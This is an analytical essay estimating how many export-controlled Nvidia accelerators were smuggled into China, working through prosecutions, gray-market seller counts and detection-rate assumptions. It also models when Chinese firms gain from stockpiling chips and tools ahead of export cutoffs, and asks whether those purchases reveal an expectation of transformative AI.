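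Sun's guilty plea establishes his part in a conspiracy, but not how many chips were smuggled. According to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*, prosecutors say a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and at least $510 million worth went on to China between late April and mid-May 2025. They also allege that the buyer sent most of its servers to China. Epoch AI therefore assumes between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth reached China. Tom's Hardware reports that Alibaba received the servers, which Alibaba denies.

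Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company that buys Nvidia servers and rents out their computing power. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, while Nvidia had catalogued about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch AI uses the difference, 50,000, as its upper estimate of how many went to China, and zero as its lower estimate. Some of the uncatalogued chips could have been in transit, in storage or at sites Nvidia had not visited.

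The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and the Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation. Their joint statement announced no charges, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed, five affiliates and an Alibaba subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, on its trade blacklist. The department cited a "significant risk" of involvement in diversion, which is a lower bar than proof of diversion. Alibaba says Apex has never diverted chips, according to Hindustan Times' *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling links*.

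Other reports conflict on where Megaspeed's servers went. The Wall Street Journal has reported that some went to a Shanghai technology company, according to ETV Bharat's *Chinese National Charged In Singapore Played Key Role In Megaspeed* (2026). Malaysia's prime minister has said there is no evidence that the hardware left his country, but his trade ministry is still investigating, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to inventory its chips. A credible count would narrow the smuggling estimates more than any refinement of the models.

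Only one case in the list has both a guilty plea and an agreed number of chips. Alan Hao Hsu and his company Hao Global pleaded guilty to smuggling H100s and H200s. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) describes this as the first conviction in an AI-chip diversion case. His plea agreement covers 1,776 chips believed to have reached China, which is 0.6% of Epoch AI's total.

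### Scaling up for undetected smuggling

The list can be too high, because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It can also be too low, because investigators and journalists miss some schemes. Epoch AI corrects for both:

*smuggled total = alleged diversions × share that reached China × accuracy of reports ÷ detection rate*

The detection rate is the fraction of all smuggled computing capacity that has come to public notice. Epoch AI draws each uncertain input at random from a plausible range, calculates a total, and repeats this many times to get a range of totals. For example, suppose three-quarters of the alleged Supermicro quantity reached China, half of Megaspeed's missing chips did, and all of the other cases were successful. That gives 191,000 H100e. Multiplying by 80%, Epoch AI's median for the accuracy of reports, gives 153,000. Dividing by its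 median detection rate of 25% gives about 610,000. The full simulation has a median of 530,000.

The detection rate is the assumption that affects the estimate most and is hardest to check. The middle column below uses the single values just described. The column to its left counts only the $510 million for Supermicro and nothing for Megaspeed. The last column counts every allegation in full.

| Detection rate | Stricter reading of the cases | Discounted roughly as Epoch AI does | Every allegation in full |
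|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 470,000 | 1,530,000 | 2,820,000 |
| 25% | 190,000 | 610,000 | 1,130,000 |
| 50% | 90,000 | 310,000 | 560,000 |
| 80% | 60,000 | 190,000 | 350,000 |

Lowering the detection rate from 80% to 10% multiplies the total by eight. The resulting totals in the middle column span almost exactly Epoch AI's 90% range for this method, 180,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI's text gives 10% to 80% as the plausible range for detection, though one of its notes gives 60% as the upper limit.

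Epoch AI chose its 25% detection rate by analogy, citing estimates that investigators detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. It also argues that detecting smuggling networks is easier than intercepting single shipments, because catching a repeat offender exposes earlier deals. The limited budget for American enforcement suggests a lower rate. CNAS calculates that the smugglers in three reported cases probably made about $140 million in profit, more than double the export-control bureau's annual enforcement budget of $55 million.

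A single detection rate is also questionable because two cases supply most of the list. A scheme that buys billions of dollars of servers through a little-known company is more conspicuous than a broker who moves a few hundred chips. If investigators notice 80% of what the giant schemes move but only 10% of the rest, the same discounted figures give a total of about 400,000 H100e, most of it from small operators. Applying 25% to the whole list instead implies that undetected schemes moved another 460,000 H100e, more than three times everything alleged in the Supermicro case.

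Cases that have surfaced since April have been much smaller than that. Taiwan indicted nine people in a case involving 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, and 74 of the servers reached China. In California, officials arrested a technology executive accused of smuggling $300 million of Nvidia servers. At the Supermicro case's ratio of dollars to computing power, $300 million is about 17,000 H100e. These cases are not evidence of a large hidden flow, but they don't rule one out, since investigations take years.

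### Counting from the sellers' end

Epoch AI's other method estimates the number of smuggled chips from sales on the Chinese gray market, regardless of how the chips left legal channels. It multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells in a year, and both figures come from news reports. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in July 2024 and spoke to 25 of them. A month later The New York Times found almost 100 shops and spoke to 11. One seller told the Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000.

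For 2024, Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 sellers, with a midpoint of about 75. It uses CNAS's range of 204 to 12,000 chips per seller per year, which runs from a small trader moving 17 chips a month to a wholesaler. The geometric mean of that range is about 1,600 chips, and multiplying it by 75 sellers gives 120,000 chips for the year.

However, a few large sellers raise the average well above the median. If volumes follow the usual skewed pattern, with mostly small sellers and a few enormous ones, the average seller handles about 2,700 chips and the market total is about 200,000. Some companies import chips without a broker, so Epoch AI assumes that brokers handle 82% of the flow and divides by 0.82, which raises the two totals to about 145,000 and 245,000. Its published figure for 2024, which blends both methods, is 169,000 chips.

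The gray market grew while the H20 ban was in force, from April to July 2025. The Financial Times traced at least $1 billion of chip sales in three months, almost $400 million of which went through one company, Gate of the Era. Epoch AI estimates that $1 billion bought about 24,000 chips, which implies that Gate of the Era sold about 9,600 in the quarter. That is a rate of about 38,000 a year, so Epoch AI raised its ceiling for a single seller in those months to 40,000.

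Sellers have good and bad years together because they all depend on the same rules and the same supply of chips. Epoch AI therefore includes a shock that affects all 75 sellers at once. Without it, random errors about individual sellers would largely cancel out, and the range would be too narrow. The method gives a median of about 700,000 H100e through 2025, with a 90% range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

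The main weakness of adding up sellers' reported volumes is that brokers sell to each other. Most of the sellers in the reports CNAS reviewed said they worked with several distributors. If a wholesaler sells 1,000 chips to a retailer who sells them to a cloud company, the total includes those chips twice. Sellers also have reason to exaggerate their business to potential customers.

### Why the two counts are not added together

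Epoch AI averages its two counts instead of adding them because the same smuggled chip can belong in both, for example if it leaves a warehouse in Malaysia and ends up with a broker in Shenzhen. The overlap is hard to trace in detail. Some of the Supermicro servers that allegedly went to China in spring 2025 may be the ones the Financial Times found on sale in the following weeks. Five deals, totaling about 9,300 chips, are named in both of Epoch AI's lists.

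The diversion list may also include some chips twice. Li Ming, whose 5,600 chips are listed separately, was reportedly a central figure in Megaspeed's network. If some of his chips are also among Megaspeed's missing 50,000, the list's total is slightly too high.

Averaging the two counts also raises the median, because both methods allow for a small chance of a very large total. In each run, Epoch AI takes one draw from each method and averages them, giving more weight to the diversion side. For example, if each method gives 300, 500 or 1,300 with equal probability, each has a median of 500, but the median of their simple average is 800.

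The average also has a narrower range than either method alone. Its lower end is 290,000 H100e, compared with 180,000 and 230,000 for the two methods. The narrower range is justified only to the extent that the methods' errors are independent, but both methods rely on what journalists and prosecutors happened to notice. Epoch AI calls it almost certain that the true total exceeds 300,000, which is a stronger claim than its own simulation supports.

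### Rented chips outside China

Epoch AI's estimate excludes chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies use over the internet. Those chips never enter China, and American rules generally allowed this remote use at the time of the estimate. ChinaTalk includes these chips and estimates that Chinese companies had about 2.8 million H100e from all sources, with rented capacity one of the two largest parts. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026, according to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

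In 2025, Alibaba could legally use a chip remotely in a Malaysian data centre, but the same chip would have been contraband in Shanghai. Part of the unresolved question about the 50,000 chips in the Megaspeed case is whether to count them as rented or smuggled.

Under a rule that Washington released on 16 November 2026, suppliers need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will give a Chinese-owned company access to more than 12 million points of total processing performance (*BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, The National Law Review, 2026). That is roughly the combined performance of 760 H100s. Chinese companies that lose rented capacity may turn to the gray market, so the smuggling estimates for 2025 are a poor guide to 2027.

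### Much larger and much smaller claims

In November 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis claimed that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware had reached China. It did not publish the number of chips or the mix of models. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* divided the total power by the power rating of a single chip to get 1.5 million chips if all were B200s, or 2.1 million if all were H200s.

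But servers also need power for processors, fans and networking. An eight-chip H100 server draws up to about 10 kilowatts, and a B200 server about 14. If the 1.5 gigawatts covers whole servers, it corresponds to 1.2 to 2.1 million H100e. That is still two to three times Epoch AI's median, although the SemiAnalysis figure probably includes most of 2026.

Nvidia says that smuggling is negligible. In *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, a spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that recent court cases involved less than half of one percent of controlled products. Court cases include only detected smuggling, so the total could be closer to Epoch AI's estimate of 3% of the world's computing capacity. If a quarter of smuggling were detected, for example, half a percent would become 2%. Nvidia has a strong interest in a low estimate, while SemiAnalysis,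 which favours stricter enforcement, has a strong interest in a high one.

Some published numbers are mistakes or assumptions. Fernholz's *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models* credits Epoch AI with an estimate of about two million smuggled chips in 2024 and 2025, but Epoch AI's April report gives 466,000. Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026) repeats a figure of 276,000 smuggled chips for 2026, which comes from the Institute for Progress's assumption that 4% of planned American production will leak to China.

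### What smuggling does to the evidence from purchases

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought in three times as much computing capacity as China imported legally in H20s, which totaled about 220,000 H100e. Even the low end of its combined range exceeds the H20 total, though the diversion count alone allows for a smaller amount. ChinaTalk estimates all of China's legal imports of American accelerators since 2020 at about 460,000 H100e, still less than Epoch's smuggling median. The comparison is less lopsided for running chatbots, because the roughly 1.5 million H20s can together read more data per second than 466,000 smuggled chips.

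Smuggling is so large that the spike-and-dip test for front-loading does not work on declared imports of accelerators. Legal H20 deliveries stopped in April 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that smuggling tripled, from 159,000 H100e in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. Many Chinese companies may therefore have replaced the lost H20s with smuggled chips. Someone using only customs records would conclude that the inflow of computing power had collapsed, and might infer that these companies were living off a stockpile.

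The timing suggests this kind of replacement. The $510 million of servers in the Supermicro indictment allegedly moved within weeks of the H20 ban, and Epoch AI says gray-market demand appeared to weaken when Washington promised licences again in July. Smugglers also seem to have hurried to beat the April controls. One Hong Kong company traded $8.7 million of Nvidia chips on a single day in March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*.

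Companies probably start using most smuggled chips quickly, since they have paid well above the American price for chips that lose value every year. The direct evidence of use is thin but consistent with this. An Israeli security firm identified 32 banned B300s running in China Telecom's network. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, analysed the published weights of leading Chinese models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's V4. He found traces of training on chips from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300. His method can't show whether those chips were in China or in a rented data centre abroad. The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026) reports that a White House adviser has said Moonshot used high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand.

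A working gray market also reduces the need to stockpile. In mid-2025 a banned server cost around $489,000 in China, about 50% more than similar products in the United States, according to PC Gamer's *Financial Times report suggests chip smugglers shifted an alleged $1 billion worth*. One distributor compared the trade to a seafood market with no shortage of sellers. A company that can count on buying chips next year at a 50% premium would stockpile only if holding them for a year cost less than paying the premium.

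Smuggling works better for small buyers than for large ones. A startup can buy 300 chips from a broker, but ByteDance ordered almost 70,000 A800s at once. Large companies also have more to lose, as when an Alibaba subsidiary was blacklisted on suspicion alone. So the reserves that Tencent and Baidu described to investors are easier to explain as protection against a cutoff than a startup's purchases are.

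Buyers valued the chips at no less than the price they paid, but the premium doesn't explain why. When there are many sellers, competition pushes the price towards what smugglers need to cover their expenses and the risk of prison, so many buyers may have been willing to pay more. By mid-2026, black-market prices had doubled within months, according to a Financial Times report cited by Expansión. Demand may have risen, or enforcement may have made chips harder to bring in. Not all known buyers are AI laboratories. In one of the largest single deals that journalists have documented, a broker supplied a Chinese maker of electrical appliances with 2,400 H100s for $120 million.

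## Buying early as a hedge against a cutoff

A company that expects to need a chip or a machine next year can buy it now, or wait and risk that sellers will be barred from supplying it. Which is cheaper depends on four numbers. Let *r* be the yearly cost of holding the good (interest, storage and insurance), *d* the yearly fall in the price of equal performance, and *q* the cutoff probability, which is the buyer's estimate of the chance that the good becomes unavailable within the year. Let *m* be the cost after a cutoff as a multiple of today's price. That cost is the gray-market price or the loss from doing without, whichever is smaller.

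### The break-even probability

Set today's price at 1. A company that buys now and stores the good for a year pays 1 + r. A company that waits pays 1 − d if sales are still legal and m if they are not, so on average it pays

*cost of waiting = (1 − q) × (1 − d) + q × m*

Buying now is cheaper when 1 + r is less than this, which rearranges to

*q > (r + d) ÷ (m − 1 + d)*

The numerator is what the early buyer loses if no cutoff comes, and the denominator is the gap between the price after a cutoff and the price without one. The values below are illustrative.

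| Good | r | d | m | Buy now if q exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | 8% | 30% | 2 | 29% |
| Accelerator | 8% | 30% | 3 | 17% |
| Lithography machine | 8% | 5% | 3 | 6% |

In the first row, a $10,000 accelerator has cost its owner $10,800 after a year in a warehouse. A buyer who waits pays $7,000 if the chip is still on sale and $20,000 if it isn't. With a 29% chance of a cutoff, waiting also costs about $10,800 on average.

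The last two rows differ only in d. An accelerator stored for a year loses almost a third of its value as newer chips come out, so the risk of a ban has to be high to justify stockpiling it. A lithography machine loses little value, so a 6% risk is enough to justify buying early. Its m is also probably higher than 3, because smugglers can't easily supply one and a factory without lithography can't use its other equipment. At m = 5, the threshold is about 3%.

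The same reasoning may partly explain why Chinese imports of lithography machines grew so much faster than imports of etchers in 2023. Chinese companies make usable etchers, which keeps m low for those tools. American Affairs' *Innovation under Pressure* (2026) forecasts that by 2028 every new Chinese factory could use domestic machines for half its tools, even without government support.

The case for storing machines is weaker if a ban on sales also ends the maker's maintenance. If a stored machine then does only half the work it should, it covers half the need, and the threshold rises from 6% to about 24%. Buyers therefore have good reason to store spare parts as well. But a chipmaker can lose servicing and still grow. According to American Affairs, the memory maker YMTC has had no new American tools since 2022, and no servicing for the ones it already owned, and it is still expanding.

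### What a cutoff has cost accelerator buyers

Gray-market prices give a rough idea of m. In mid-2025, a banned Nvidia server cost about 50% more in China than similar products in the United States. If the American price had not fallen since the buyer's decision, m would be 1.5 and the threshold 48%. If it had fallen by 30%, m would be about 1.05, and buying a year early would not have saved money even if the ban had been certain. At those prices, anyone who could use the gray market had little reason to stockpile.

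By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year before, according to a source in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. A company that had bought in October 2025 and waited would have done very well. Over that year Washington had reopened H200 sales and imposed no new ban on the chip, while Beijing held back import approvals and demand for computing power kept growing.

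When the price of equal performance rises, d is negative. If the increase exceeds the 8% holding cost, buying early saves money even with no risk of a cutoff. Chinese companies ordering chips in the autumn of 2026 had just seen prices triple, which gave them a reason to hurry apart from the next American rule.

### How long a reserve is worth holding

The formula covers one year. For longer periods, the gray-market price should be measured against the world price at the time, because smugglers buy at that price and it keeps falling. Suppose a ban is certain and smugglers will charge double the world price. A chip bought today for 100 will have cost its owner 108 after one year and 117 after two. The same performance on the gray market will cost 140 after one year but only 98 after two. Buying early is therefore cheaper for chips needed within about 19 months, and the gray market is cheaper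 after that.

| Longest reserve worth holding if a ban is certain | Gray market at twice the world price | At three times |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators (d = 30%) | 1.6 years | 2.5 years |
| Lithography machines (d = 5%) | 5.4 years | 8.6 years |

The reserves that companies have described are within these limits. In 2023, Baidu's chief executive spoke of having a year or two of AI chips, and the Financial Times source put CXMT's and YMTC's reserves of lithography machines at three years. The comparison is rough because the limits depend on assumed values and "a year or two" is imprecise, but reserves of this size suggest that the companies were not ignoring cost.

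Holding a small reserve of any good costs little. Storing an accelerator for one month costs about 3% of its price, so covering the first month after a possible ban is worthwhile once the probability of a cutoff reaches about 3%. When a government has announced a ban with a date, that probability is close to 1, and it pays to buy anything whose price will rise by more than the cost of storing it. Samsung's customers therefore didn't need any particular view of AI to take 7 million stacks of memory in the four weeks before the HBM rule.

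### What the formula leaves out

Companies rarely leave accelerators uninstalled. A company that installs its chips early and earns 20% of their price in a year from low-priority work can subtract that 20% from the numerator, which lowers the threshold at m = 2 from 29% to 14%. If the chips earn 38%, buying early pays for itself. So a cloud company could sensibly buy accelerators ahead of its main need, even though buying them to store unused would be a bad investment.

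The formula also compares averages, but many buyers care more about the worst case. With a 10% cutoff probability and m = 3, waiting for the $10,000 accelerator costs $9,300 on average, while buying now costs $10,800. A company that would fail without the chips may still pay the extra $1,500, just as homeowners pay more for fire insurance than their average loss.

If a buyer can cancel an order for free, any risk of a cutoff justifies placing it, because the order, unlike a purchase, has no holding cost and no loss of value. Orders also hold a place in the queue, which matters when ASML takes 18 months to deliver.

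Addison (2023) writes in *China's hoard of chip-making tools* that state subsidies paid for much of the equipment buying. If the state carries the holding cost, r is zero and the threshold for a lithography machine falls to about 2%. Subsidies can also lead to purchases that serve no chipmaking purpose. A start-up in Wuhan used an ASML machine to help win more than $2 billion from the provincial government. Two weeks later it pledged the machine as security for an $80 million loan, and the company collapsed at the end of 2020 without making a wafer.

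### Huawei before September 2020

Huawei faced this choice when its business was phones and telephone networks. It had seen what a cutoff could do when Washington imposed its ban on ZTE in April 2018. Council on Foreign Relations' *Did Huawei's Chip Stockpiling Bring China's 2018 Trade Surplus Down?* cites reports that Huawei stored three months' to a year's worth of chips in late 2018. The article considers this plausible because China's imports of manufactured goods had grown unusually fast relative to its exports, though rising chip prices explain part of that.

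A full year's worth of chips is too high an estimate for Huawei's stockpile. The article puts Huawei's base of US-designed chips at around $20 billion, but the company's entire inventory at the end of 2018, including finished products, was about 97 billion yuan ($14 billion). For that estimate to hold, distributors would have had to hold much of the stock.

Huawei's build-up in 2019 is easier to measure. Its rotating chairman, Guo Ping, told analysts that inventory rose 73.4% to 167.4 billion yuan (CnTechPost, 2020). Sales grew 19.1%, and if inventory had grown at the same rate, it would have reached about 115 billion yuan. The other 52 billion yuan, roughly $7.5 billion, is a fair estimate of what Huawei stored as a precaution, although some of it may have been unsold phones.

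The time Huawei's stock was reported to last also grew. In May 2019, when Washington put Huawei on its trade blacklist, the company had six to twelve months of key parts and about three months of less important ones, according to Notebookcheck. A year later, it had enough Intel server processors and Xilinx programmable chips to last a year and a half to two years, according to Nikkei sources cited in CnTechPost's *Huawei has stockpiled US chips for 2 years' use including Intel CPU* (2020).

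Some of this stockpiling extended normal practice. Huawei explains in its 2019 annual report that when it decides to retire a product, it buys enough spare parts at once to last the product's remaining life. Many electronics makers do the same when a supplier discontinues a component. The calculation is the same as for a possible cutoff, except that the loss of supply is certain (q = 1).

On 15 May 2020 the United States barred chipmakers that used American technology from producing Huawei's designs. TSMC could still ship orders it had already taken if they left before mid-September, the Taipei Times (2020) reported. Huawei had rushed to place an order that one Chinese industry expert estimated at about half a year's supply, according to Asia Business Daily's *Huawei Focuses on Semiconductor Stockpiling During US Sanctions Grace Period*.

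But the most important purchases had started earlier. TSMC began raising output of Huawei's Tiangang chip, the main component of its 5G base stations, in late 2019, months before the rule. It shipped more than 2 million of them before the cutoff, according to a Bloomberg report carried by TechCentral. The orders were so large that TSMC executives wondered whether they had underestimated global demand, when Huawei was in fact buying early.

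Huawei's stockpile worked for base stations. The company told Chinese network operators that it had enough parts for 2021 and beyond, although it had to use some inferior local components that consumed more power. It promised to pay part of the operators' extra electricity bills.

Stockpiling chips did not protect Huawei's phone business. In June 2020, a Forrester analyst estimated that Huawei's high-end chips would last 12 to 18 months at most and warned that its chip designers could make no further progress without new suppliers (Taipei Times, 2020). Barrett (2021), in *Huawei's plan to stockpile chips didn't pay off*, reports another analyst's estimate that the stock would run out in the first half of 2021. Huawei's revenue fell 11% in the last quarter of 2020.

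The two outcomes are roughly what the formula predicts. A base station sells for years with the same chip, while new phones need a new chip every year, so a reserve of phone chips loses value much faster. Google's withdrawal of its apps from Huawei's new models in 2019 also hurt phone sales abroad, regardless of chip supply.

Huawei's cash flow fell by $8.6 billion in 2020, or 61.5%, to $5.4 billion, which Barrett blames on the rush to buy early. That fall overstates the cost, because paying for chips early only moves the spending forward. At an annual holding cost of 8%, the extra $7.5 billion of inventory cost about $0.6 billion a year, plus whatever value the chips lost.

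AI was at most a small part of the motive. The people who described the stockpile to reporters talked about base stations, servers and phones. TSMC was making Huawei's first Ascend AI processor in the same period, from 2019 to September 2020, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*, so the reserve may have included some.

### SMIC's shared warehouse

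SMIC did the same with tools in 2020, buying more lithography, etching, cleaning and testing machines than it needed that year and more than a year's supply of the parts that wear out, according to a Nikkei report carried by KrASIA. It also worked with other Chinese chipmakers on a shared reserve of parts in a central warehouse. A source at an American toolmaker said SMIC had ordered more machines than its expansion plans required.

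SMIC raised its planned capital spending for 2020 from $3.1 billion to $6.7 billion, more than twice its 2019 revenue of $3.12 billion. One of its chief executives denied that the company was buying ahead of American restrictions. On 25 September the US Commerce Department told American suppliers that they would need licences to keep shipping to SMIC.

At the time, SMIC had only recently begun making 14-nanometre chips in small quantities, and ChatGPT was two years away. SMIC was worried about the campaign against Huawei, its biggest customer. SMIC's machines have also stayed useful much longer than Huawei's phone chips did. American Affairs estimates that SMIC now has enough ASML equipment to make about 70,000 advanced wafers a month, though it bought much of that equipment after 2020.

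### American importers and China's trade status

Economists have measured this behaviour in a case unrelated to chips or a technology race. Before China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, the United States renewed its normal tariff rates for Chinese goods one year at a time. If a renewal had failed, tariffs would have jumped. Importers knew each renewal date in advance, and the renewal went through every year.

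In *Taking Stock of Trade Policy Uncertainty*, Alessandria, Khan and Khederlarian (2024) found that monthly US imports from China rose before each annual decision on renewing China's normal tariff status and fell after the renewal. The swing from peak to trough was 62% of the possible tariff increase, or almost 19% for a product whose tariff could have risen by 30 percentage points. On average, importers put the chance of China losing the status at only about 3.2% a year.

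Even a 3.2% risk could justify buying early, because these importers had to hold goods for only a few weeks. For the product with a possible 30-point tariff increase, having the goods in the warehouse on decision day saves 3.2% × 30%, or about 1% of their price on average. At a holding cost of 8% a year, that pays for about six weeks of storage. Shoe and toy importers would therefore stock up every year even though they thought an increase was unlikely.

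Chinese chip buyers faced a far higher risk. In two of the three years from 2022 to 2024, Washington banned the best Nvidia accelerators that Chinese companies could still buy. Even at half that rate, one year in three, the risk is above the 29% threshold for accelerators at m = 2 and far above the threshold for tools.

### Why purchases continued after the deadlines

If companies bought early only to beat a deadline, their purchases should have dropped once it passed. American imports from China did drop after each renewal, but Chinese purchases of lithography machines stayed high through 2024, after the Dutch deadline had passed that January.

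The renewal removed the threat for a year, but Chinese chipmakers still faced it. The January deadline covered ASML's newer immersion models. The older NXT:1980i remained legal for many factories but might be restricted next. According to Addison, Gregory Allen of CSIS said in October 2023 that China had decided to buy as much equipment as it could for as long as sales were allowed. The next month, SMIC said it would ask suppliers to deliver faster so that geopolitics would not delay factories it had already started.

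A multi-year reserve also takes time to build. Suppose Chinese chipmakers needed 36 immersion machines a year and decided to build a three-year reserve in two years. They would buy 90 a year, and their purchases would dip only once the reserve was full. That rate is close to the Center for Technology and Statecraft's estimate for the NXT:1980i in 2024 and 2025, and ASML's sales to China fell afterwards.

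The figure of 36 was picked to fit, though, and hedging can't explain all of the buying. By the same estimate, Chinese chipmakers had imported only about 160 immersion machines in the previous twelve years, or about 14 a year. If their needs had stayed at that level, the purchases of 2024 and 2025 would have left them with more than ten years' supply, longer than even the most generous limit in the table above. Their needs must have grown a great deal, and CXMT's rising output suggests that they did. The risk of a cutoff explains the timing of the purchases well but their size less well.

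### Orders too large to be a hedge

Chinese companies ordered about $16 billion of H20s in the first quarter of 2025, after buying about $13.4 billion in all of Nvidia's previous fiscal year. The orders equal around 14 months' supply at the earlier rate, which is large but within the 19-month limit for accelerators. Part of this was for immediate use, because DeepSeek's success had raised the companies' needs.

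The RTX PRO 5500 cards that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered in 2026 had a total list price of more than $35 billion, according to CNA. At the earlier rate of spending by all Chinese customers, they would last about 2.6 years, a year beyond the 19-month limit. Demand for computing has grown since, which could explain some of the excess.

But the buyers don't expect to receive most of those cards. One buyer calculates that the big Chinese cloud companies will have about $8 billion worth by the end of 2027, or seven months' supply at the same rate. An order that goes mostly unfilled ties up little money unless Nvidia requires a deposit.

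The largest idle stock reporters have found is the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, which according to CNA are there because Beijing has not approved large-scale imports, not because the buyers are saving them. The early buying would be much harder to call hedging if companies had paid for millions of cards and left them in storage.

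## Whether the purchases show an expectation of transformative AI

Hedging leaves part of the buying unexplained, and some people account for the rest by a bet on AI. Spelled out, their argument has three premises:

1. Chinese buyers paid heavily to secure AI hardware.
2. Only an expectation of very large returns from AI explains this.
3. The buyers' expectations are also the state's.

If all three hold, China's leaders expect transformative AI. If the last one fails, the purchases could still reveal what a particular company expects.

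### How much the buyers paid

Chinese companies received almost $18 billion of H20s in about a year, and some paid smugglers 50% more than American prices. In early 2025, Alibaba promised to spend 380 billion yuan ($52.4 billion) on cloud and AI hardware over three years, more than its total capital spending from 2015 to 2024, according to ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*.

That article is a staged debate between a "Believer", who thinks China is racing to build AGI, and a "Skeptic". The Skeptic replies that Alibaba has promised to spend $17.5 billion a year, while Amazon spent $77.8 billion in 2024 and Microsoft $75.6 billion. I'm not persuaded by the comparison, because American companies could buy any chip Nvidia would sell them. A company barred from the best chips will probably spend less on chips, whatever it expects from AI.

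A better objection is that most of the money was spent on things other than AI. Five foreign toolmakers earned $38 billion in China in 2024, nearly three times the roughly $13.4 billion that Nvidia earned there from H20s in about the same year. Smuggled accelerators narrow the gap but don't close it. Huawei's AI chips need only a handful of the imported lithography machines. The premise that the purchases were for AI holds for accelerators and high-bandwidth memory but is doubtful for the tools.

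### Two beliefs behind the same order

Under the assumptions used for the break-even threshold for hedging, buying a $10,000 accelerator a year early costs about $3,800 more than waiting for the price to fall. Buying early is worthwhile if the chance of a cutoff, multiplied by the loss it would cause, exceeds $3,800. A buyer who thinks a cutoff is likely but would cause a modest loss could therefore place the same order as one who thinks a cutoff is unlikely but would cause a large loss.

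| Buyer | Chance of a cutoff | Loss from a cutoff, per chip | Expected loss from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expects modest returns from AI | 50% | $8,000 | $4,000 |
| Expects transformative AI | 5% | $80,000 | $4,000 |

Economists call this an identification problem. Data on more orders from the same months would not help, because each order reflects only the product of the same two unknowns. A case in which one of them is known would help.

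The gray market makes it harder to tell from small buyers' purchases whether they expect transformative AI. If a startup can buy a smuggled chip for $8,000 more than next year's legal price, a ban costs it at most $8,000 per chip, even if it expects AGI soon. Purchases should therefore reveal such expectations mainly among companies too large for smugglers to supply.

Those companies faced the same American rules in the same months, but their leaders have said very different things about AI. In early 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company's ultimate goal was AGI, which he reasoned would create the world's largest industry because wages make up half of the world's economic output. That spring Tencent's Martin Lau was sceptical of ever larger clusters. Yet both companies ordered H20s in the first quarter of 2025 and the RTX PRO 5500 in 2026. Baidu, whose Robin Li calls today's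 best AI "far from AGI", had also built up a reserve.

The comparison is crude because nobody has published how much each of the three companies ordered, and Alibaba may have bought far more than Tencent. But companies without a belief in AGI bought the same chips at the same time, which would be odd if that belief were the main reason for buying.

### What the surge does to the probability

Bayes' rule gives the effect of a piece of evidence on a belief. Here the question is whether the buyers expect transformative AI, and the evidence is the surge in purchases. Let *A* be the chance of a surge if they do expect it, and *B* the chance if they don't. Then

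*probability after the surge = (prior × A) ÷ (prior × A + (1 − prior) × B)*

where the prior is the probability an observer gave the idea before seeing the purchases. Suppose the prior is 20%, *A* is 95% and *B* is 85%. The probability after the surge is 0.19 ÷ (0.19 + 0.68), or about 22%. The likelihood ratio, *A* divided by *B*, measures how strongly the evidence favours one explanation, and here it is only 1.12.

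These values are all invented, and someone who thinks the surge is stronger evidence of belief in transformative AI will object to the 85% chance of a surge without that belief. Suppose two independent causes could produce a surge: fear of a cutoff, which would do so 70% of the time on its own, and ordinary commercial demand for AI services, which would do so 50% of the time. The chance that neither produces a surge is 30% × 50% = 15%, which leaves the 85%. If belief in transformative AI would also produce a surge on its own two times in three, the chance of no surge drops to 5%. A purchase would be more informative about that belief if the other causes were absent.

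| Other causes present | Surge with belief | Surge without belief | Probability of belief after the surge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of a cutoff and commercial demand | 95% | 85% | 22% |
| Fear of a cutoff only | 90% | 70% | 24% |
| Commercial demand only | 83% | 50% | 29% |
| Neither, with 5% allowed for anything else | 68% | 5% | 77% |

Ten independent surges with the values in the top row would raise a 20% probability to 43%. The waves of buying since 2022 would raise it less, because the same American policy prompted all of them.

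Commercial demand usually gets too little attention in this argument. It drove part of the H20 buying and most of the interest in the RTX PRO 5500. The state also creates customers through policy, and in August 2025 it set a target for "new-generation intelligent terminals" and AI agents to exceed 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Initiative on AI hailed as growth catalyst* (2025). A cloud company can plan for that demand without having a view on AGI.

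Companies that lose money on a service and still buy billions of dollars of chips for it are probably counting on future returns. In May 2024 DeepSeek cut the price of using its models to 1 yuan per million tokens (word fragments), and ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed. In an interview ChinaTalk translated as *Deepseek*, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said the big companies had much higher costs than DeepSeek and were subsidizing their prices.

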